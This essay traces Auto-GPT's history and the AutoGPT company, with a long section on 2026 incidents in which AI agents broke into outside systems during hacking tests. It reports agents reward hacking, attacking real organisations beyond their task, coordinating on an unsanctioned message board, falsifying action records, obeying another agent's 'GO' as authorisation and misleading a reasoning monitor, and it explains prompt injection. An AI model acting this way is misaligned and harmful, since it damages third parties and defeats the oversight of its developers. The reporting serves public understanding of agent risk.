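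An agent would not need to be superintelligent for a criminal to use it for fraud or hacking, only competent enough to make the attempt profitable. In 2023, Auto-GPT's unreliability limited this risk.

Prompt injection, in which an AI system wrongly treats text in a web page or file as an instruction, can turn an honest user's agent against that user. Agents are prone to it because the scaffold puts the user's goals and the material the agent fetches into the same prompt, and the model cannot reliably tell which words are instructions it should follow. A chatbot may only give a bad answer as a result, but an agent with access to email or a bank account can act on the planted instruction. Mowshowitz predicted that anyone who gave an agent free access to the internet or their emails without taking this risk seriously would probably regret it.

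### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It was the first publicly known case of an autonomous agent system designing and carrying out such an attack, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and meant each to work alone, without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack.

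Early coverage, such as Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. METR examined the agents' written reasoning and concluded that the main motive was to find out how the test was scored. Many agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the agents there had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but expected the scoring software to check how they got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

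Nobody had told these agents to harm anyone outside the test. They broke into a real company while trying to pass it, whereas ChaosGPT, which had been ordered to destroy humanity, got no further than posting on Twitter. The comparison suggests that an agent's ability, and how far it will go to finish a task, can matter more than how sinister its goal sounds. OpenAI lists "reward hacking", or scoring well by unintended means, among the causes, and illustrates it with a boat-racing game in which an AI circles for points. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had used the same kind of example to illustrate a problem they thought language agents would avoid, but reinforcement learning brought it back.

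The attack also did not depend on the self-protection that Constantin thought models lacked. METR found that some agents ran experiments because the results might help the other agents, even though doing so was likely to make them fail their own tasks.

The evidence on readable reasoning is mixed. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway, while a few wrote that it was unethical and declined. OpenAI has software that monitors such reasoning and raises an alarm, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI later found that the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, which supports Herd. The records of what the agents did were less dependable. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it examined, though the agents showed little sign of trying to disguise their reasoning.

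Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In their reasoning, the models wrote that they took the real internet for a simulation, and Anthropic at first accepted this explanation. In September, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident and withdrew that conclusion, saying it should not have relied only on what Claude had written about its beliefs.

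Its researchers had rerun parts of the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic calls the two faults "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". One of its monitors would have missed the incident because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, and the monitor came to the same conclusion. This illustrates the objection to Herd and to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, because the reasoning was in plain English and reading it made the monitor less likely to raise an alarm.

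OpenAI's agents also had a weakness much like the one behind prompt injection. One agent had stopped because it lacked permission for the attack. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. No outsider had planted the message, but the agent had still accepted an order from a source with no authority.

All these incidents occurred in hacking tests with the usual safeguards reduced or switched off, so they probably overstate the danger in ordinary use. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and scaffold could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure in such tests more than a hundredfold. In Anthropic's simulated repeat of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

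### Whether they were the promised alarms

In some ways these incidents fit Mowshowitz's forecast. He had expected agents to be weak at first and to become more robust and "a lot scarier" with GPT-5-generation models. When agents did cause serious trouble, the damage was limited, the companies involved published detailed accounts, and OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

An earlier, smaller warning had not prevented the intrusion. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know what it meant, and the tests resumed. OpenAI detected the intrusion only on 19 July, more than a week after it began. The agents were running inside the company, mostly on a model it never planned to release, so public experiments with programs like Auto-GPT could not have revealed what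 that model would do.

The larger alarm drew a more substantial response. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires reasoning monitors on tests of its strongest models. After the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic added tests for the faults it had found and gave METR wide access so that METR could conduct its own inquiry. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to create the means to slow AI development.

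A week after the disclosure, however, Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was in Washington to push for a quick release of its latest model. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, doubted that companies would slow down unless the law made them pay for the harm they cause.

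The economist Tyler Cowen apparently found it reassuring that the first such attack did so little harm. Scott Alexander, in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), replied that a cancer can be serious even if its first symptom is mild. Alexander's argument is stronger, because the models are still improving and the small loss from one attack is little evidence of how much harm the next will do.

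So the incidents count as the early warnings Mowshowitz hoped for, and people responded to them. They are weaker evidence that releasing Auto-GPT early made the world safer, because companies had strong commercial reasons to build agents anyway. Companies also affect how much anyone can learn from such warnings. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from the report. OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry, which excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

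## What Richards has said about agents, and the company he built

Richards took little part in the debate over the risks of agents. In April 2023 he told Motherboard, Vice's technology section, that greater autonomy had to be balanced against risk and that human supervision was "still recommended". In line with this advice, Auto-GPT asked for approval at each step by default. He does not seem to have commented publicly on ChaosGPT, whose author ran it in continuous mode. He gave his fullest account of his views in the 2024 interview with OpenUK, an organisation that promotes open technology in Britain. No later interview with him appears to be public.

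In that interview, he told OpenUK that AI could indirectly solve "almost every problem that humanity faces today" because it "solves intelligence". He expected great technological advances in climate, energy, food and health. Before superintelligence arrived, he expected agents to take over the drudgery of working at a computer, and he compared this to having a team in your pocket. He gave no argument that a shortage of intelligence is the main obstacle to solving these problems. A better battery design would help with the climate, for example, but somebody would still have to pay for the factories to make the batteries.

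Richards also told OpenUK that the program carried out actions "with the user's express authorisation". This was true in the default setting, at least for users who approved one command at a time. Anyone who typed "y -5" authorised five commands before the model had written them, and in continuous mode the user authorised only the goals.

### The case for open release

Richards released Auto-GPT under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. He told OpenUK he had known at once that agents could do great good or leave the world "far worse", and that the outcome would depend on who could use them. He worried that if a large company developed agents in secret, its leaders would keep them to themselves and use them to replace expensive staff. A business that had earned billions and paid billions in wages would then keep all the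 money. If everyone had the same program, he said, a person with an idea but little money could attempt things that only the wealthy could afford before, which would level the playing field "somewhat".

"Somewhat" is about right, because Auto-GPT gave people equal access only to the scaffold, while OpenAI still controlled the model. A large company could afford far more calls than an individual, and the MIT licence allowed it to use the free program to replace staff. The investor Nathan Benaich told Kahn in April 2023 that agents might one day run on free models as good as GPT-4. Open models have since overtaken the GPT-4 of 2023, and Richards's company now lets users run them on their own computers. This makes people less dependent on OpenAI, but large companies can still buy more computing power.

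Richards was roughly half right about closed companies. OpenAI and Anthropic sell agents to anyone who will pay, so they did not keep the technology to themselves. But they do withhold some models, including the one that most of OpenAI's agents were using when they broke into Hugging Face.

A more serious objection is that equal access also gives agents to people who want to do harm. Kahn wrote that agents able to write and run code could help with cyberattacks and fraud, or produce false stories and spread them automatically. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn it was easy to imagine such systems becoming difficult to control, but thought the most immediate risk was a large bill from OpenAI.

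Richards himself had said that the outcome depended on who had access, yet his answer dealt only with companies. His view of AI's power strengthens the objection, because a technology that could solve almost any problem would also be useful to Bengio's "genocidal human". Releasing Auto-GPT probably did little harm, since GPT-4 was a weak agent and other programmers could have written a similar scaffold in days. This defence weakens as models improve, and Richards did not tell OpenUK whether he would stop releasing code if models became capable enough.

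### The company and its first promises

Richards founded the company AutoGPT in July 2023, according to his *Case study* (2024), also for OpenUK. It hired most of the open-source project's maintainers, according to AI Engineer's *AutoGPT*. That October, Richards, Naihin and van der Leer (2023) presented *The Future of Work*, a talk about the company's plans, at the AI Engineer Summit in San Francisco. A colleague introduced only as Craig ended the talk by announcing that Redpoint Ventures, an American investment firm, had invested $12 million. Redpoint's *AutoGPT* lists this as a seed investment, which is early funding for a start-up.

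The company stayed in the UK and remained small, with 15 people working remotely on three continents at the end of 2024. Eight were full-time staff and the rest were part-time contractors. Kahn had suggested in 2023 that free programs like Auto-GPT might threaten Adept and Inflection, start-ups that were building commercial assistants and had raised $415 million and $225 million respectively. In the case study, Richards's company complained that strict policies in Britain kept it from using some of the newest AI technology available in the US, but it did not name the technology or the rules.

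Richards introduced the summit talk, but Silen Naihin, one of the company's founding engineers, gave most of it, including everything about testing and safety. Naihin said that in the early months volunteers had proposed a change to the code every two hours, and the team could not tell which changes were improvements. The team therefore built a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for agents. During August 2023, the success rate of the open-source agents it tested rose from about 35% to 55%. Naihin called the results noisy and said they did not belong in a research paper.

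Naihin expected prompt injection to remain a problem permanently. Naihin also described a danger that needed no attacker, calling it "innocently malicious". A user had asked another open-source agent, Open Interpreter, to delete the JSON files in one folder, and it had deleted all the JSON files on the laptop. Naihin thought that agents would need full control of a computer to do everything a person can do with one, which would make such mistakes more damaging. Naihin concluded that a 99% success rate was not enough for a commercial agent and that it "has to be 100%", because a single badly judged email could lose a contract.

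No agent could meet that standard if prompt injection is a permanent problem, and human assistants don't meet it either. A company can, however, catch mistakes before they cause harm or leave fewer decisions to the model. In November 2023 Naihin and several co-authors, some from outside the company, published a paper on testing agents on the open internet while a second program watches their actions and stops unsafe tests. For its own product, the company mostly chose to leave fewer decisions to the model.

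### From a loop to a workflow

The AutoGPT Platform came out on 24 September 2024. In the announcement, *Introducing the AutoGPT Platform*, Richards (2024) described an agent as "essentially an automated workflow that you design". The user builds the workflow in a visual editor by connecting blocks, each of which performs one action. A block might fetch data from another service, send text to a language model, run a script, or check a condition and choose between two branches. The output of one block becomes the input of the next. An event can start the workflow, so it can run for months without anyone opening it.

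One of the company's examples finds customers for a business. The first part finds firms of a given type in a given place. The second searches the web for their email addresses and checks them, the third writes each firm a message that mentions its recent news, and the last saves the messages as drafts. With Auto-GPT in 2023, the user would have typed "find me customers" and GPT-4 would have decided at each step whether to search, write or stop. On the Platform, the user sets the order of the steps beforehand and the model supplies text at particular points. The model can still get a fact about a customer wrong, but it can't issue a command that doesn't exist or switch to an unrelated task.

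This makes long jobs more reliable because the model has fewer chances to fail. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes a ten-step job about 60% of the time. If only three steps need the model, and ordinary code carries out the other seven without fail, the figure rises to 86%. The user can also check each block to see where a failed run went wrong.

The drawback is that somebody has to know how to do the job before automating it, and a fixed workflow often fails in situations its designer did not foresee. Richards pointed out that a Platform agent need not contain any AI. Since the user chose the steps, many of these agents were ordinary automation with a language model in places. Richards presented the Platform as "the beginning of a new era", but he also promised "predictable" execution through "specific constraints", and Auto-GPT had offered neither. In effect, he had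 accepted that the open-ended autonomy of 2023 was too unreliable to sell.

In November the company introduced Agent Blocks, which let a user package a whole workflow and place it inside a larger one, according to AutoGPT's *Agent Blocks Overview*. AutoGPT's *Introducing Agent Blocks* (2024) compared the original program to a jack-of-all-trades, "ultimately limited by the need to be a generalist". The post is credited to Otto, the company's octopus mascot, but the company's author page lists it among Richards's articles. Only thirteen months earlier, Craig had asked the summit audience to help build the world's best open-source generalist agent.

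Under the new plan, people would deal with a few agents at the top, which would direct hundreds or thousands of specialist agents. The company thought this was a crucial step towards AGI. By the end of the year, Richards's case study described a future in which hundreds of agents would work together "without human intervention".

The diagnosis looks weaker now, because the later progress of general models suggests that Auto-GPT's main limit was GPT-4 rather than its breadth. The specialist agents also called the same general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and were specialized only by their instructions and the order of their steps. Large groups of agents have problems of their own too. For example, one of OpenAI's agents took another's "GO" as permission to join an attack.

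### The forecast for 2024

Richards had predicted to OpenUK that in 2024 the technology would become "an indispensable part of the lives of individuals all over the world", doing their daily digital chores, but it did not. His own Platform arrived in the last third of the year, and the Agent Blocks post of 22 November still invited readers to join a waitlist. Even so, the year-end case study called AutoGPT "an indispensable tool for users worldwide". It cited 169,000 GitHub stars as evidence of success but gave no number of users.

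The star count mostly reflects the excitement of 2023. AI Engineer counted about 186,900 stars in August 2026, more than half of them from the program's first three weeks. Richards was right about what people would want from agents, but at least two years too early. Agents that enthusiasts used for everyday chores, such as OpenClaw, spread in early 2026. The company's *What's New* page suggests a similar delay, since it didn't list live subscriptions as a new feature until the release of May and June 2026, titled *Smarter Automation, Fresher Design, Open for Business*.

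### Two licences

The original program, now called AutoGPT Classic, and most of the other code in the repository stayed under the MIT licence. The folder that contains the Platform has the Polyform Shield licence, which lets people read, change and use the code, including for profit, but not in a product that competes with AutoGPT's own. Richards said a firm can probably run the Platform in the background of an online writing tool, or use it to prepare a report for a client. He said it can't sell outsiders direct access to the Platform, or put a wrapper around the software and market it as a rival.

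The case study acknowledges that this licence "does not qualify as open source". It calls the arrangement "open core", a common business model in which a company gives away part of its software and earns money from the rest. In November 2026, AutoGPT still described the repository as holding "Open-source AutoGPT platform source code".

Richards argued that the restriction let the company publish more, including the code for its server and its marketplace, where users find agents that others have built. That is a reasonable defence. Little changed for people who only want agents to help with their own work, since they can still run the Platform on their own machines, paying only for the computer and the model. The restriction matters more to anyone who wants to start an agent business. In 2023 they could have built a direct competitor on Richards's code, which is the sort of opportunity he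 said equal access would create.

The licence also stops a giant cloud company from selling the Platform as its own service, so it serves part of his original aim. But at the summit Craig had said that the team chose Redpoint because the firm was so dedicated to "staying open source", and within a year the company's main product was not open source. Neither licence forbids harmful uses, and competitors are the only people Richards has barred from using the code.

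### Security and the return to goals

In March 2025 three members of the team attended the first session of the Secure Open Source Fund, which GitHub had launched with $1.25 million for 125 projects, about $10,000 each. AutoGPT (2025) reported that August that the team had found flaws in the automated jobs GitHub runs on the project's code that could have let intruders in, and had fixed them with help from GitHub's security staff. The team also rewrote a security policy that had been inadequate for handling the most serious reports, set up software to scan the code for known weaknesses, and listed more than twenty further tasks.

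The measures the company described were ordinary software security. They were worthwhile, because an intruder who altered the code could reach everyone who installed it. But none of them would stop an agent from obeying a malicious web page or deleting the wrong files, the two dangers Naihin had raised at the summit.

The current product's controls come closer. In 2026 the company added AutoPilot, which turns a request in plain English into a workflow, and by November it was selling a team of 33 "Experts", agents with names and job titles such as account executive. The user tells another agent, Otto, what they want, and Otto divides the work among the Experts. The company advertises "No workflow canvas required" on its website, though it keeps the visual builder for people who want to set the steps themselves. The standard plan costs $50 a month and the largest individual plan $320, and the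 company charges separately for workflow runs.

Auto-GPT's original idea was to give an agent a goal and let it work out the rest. Better models have made this practical enough for the company to return to it, but with a different kind of supervision. Auto-GPT asked users to approve even harmless searches, which tempted them to approve everything without reading. Users now choose which accounts each Expert can open and how much it can spend without permission, $20 in the company's example. In the demonstration on the website, the agents send nothing until the user agrees.

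This is a better use of people's attention because it asks them for a decision when a mistake would matter, but it does not remove the risk. The Platform can connect to Gmail, company databases and a digital wallet for agents' payments, and an agent that reads someone's email can still come across planted instructions. The company warns its customers that "AI output still needs your judgment", much the same advice Richards gave Motherboard in 2023.
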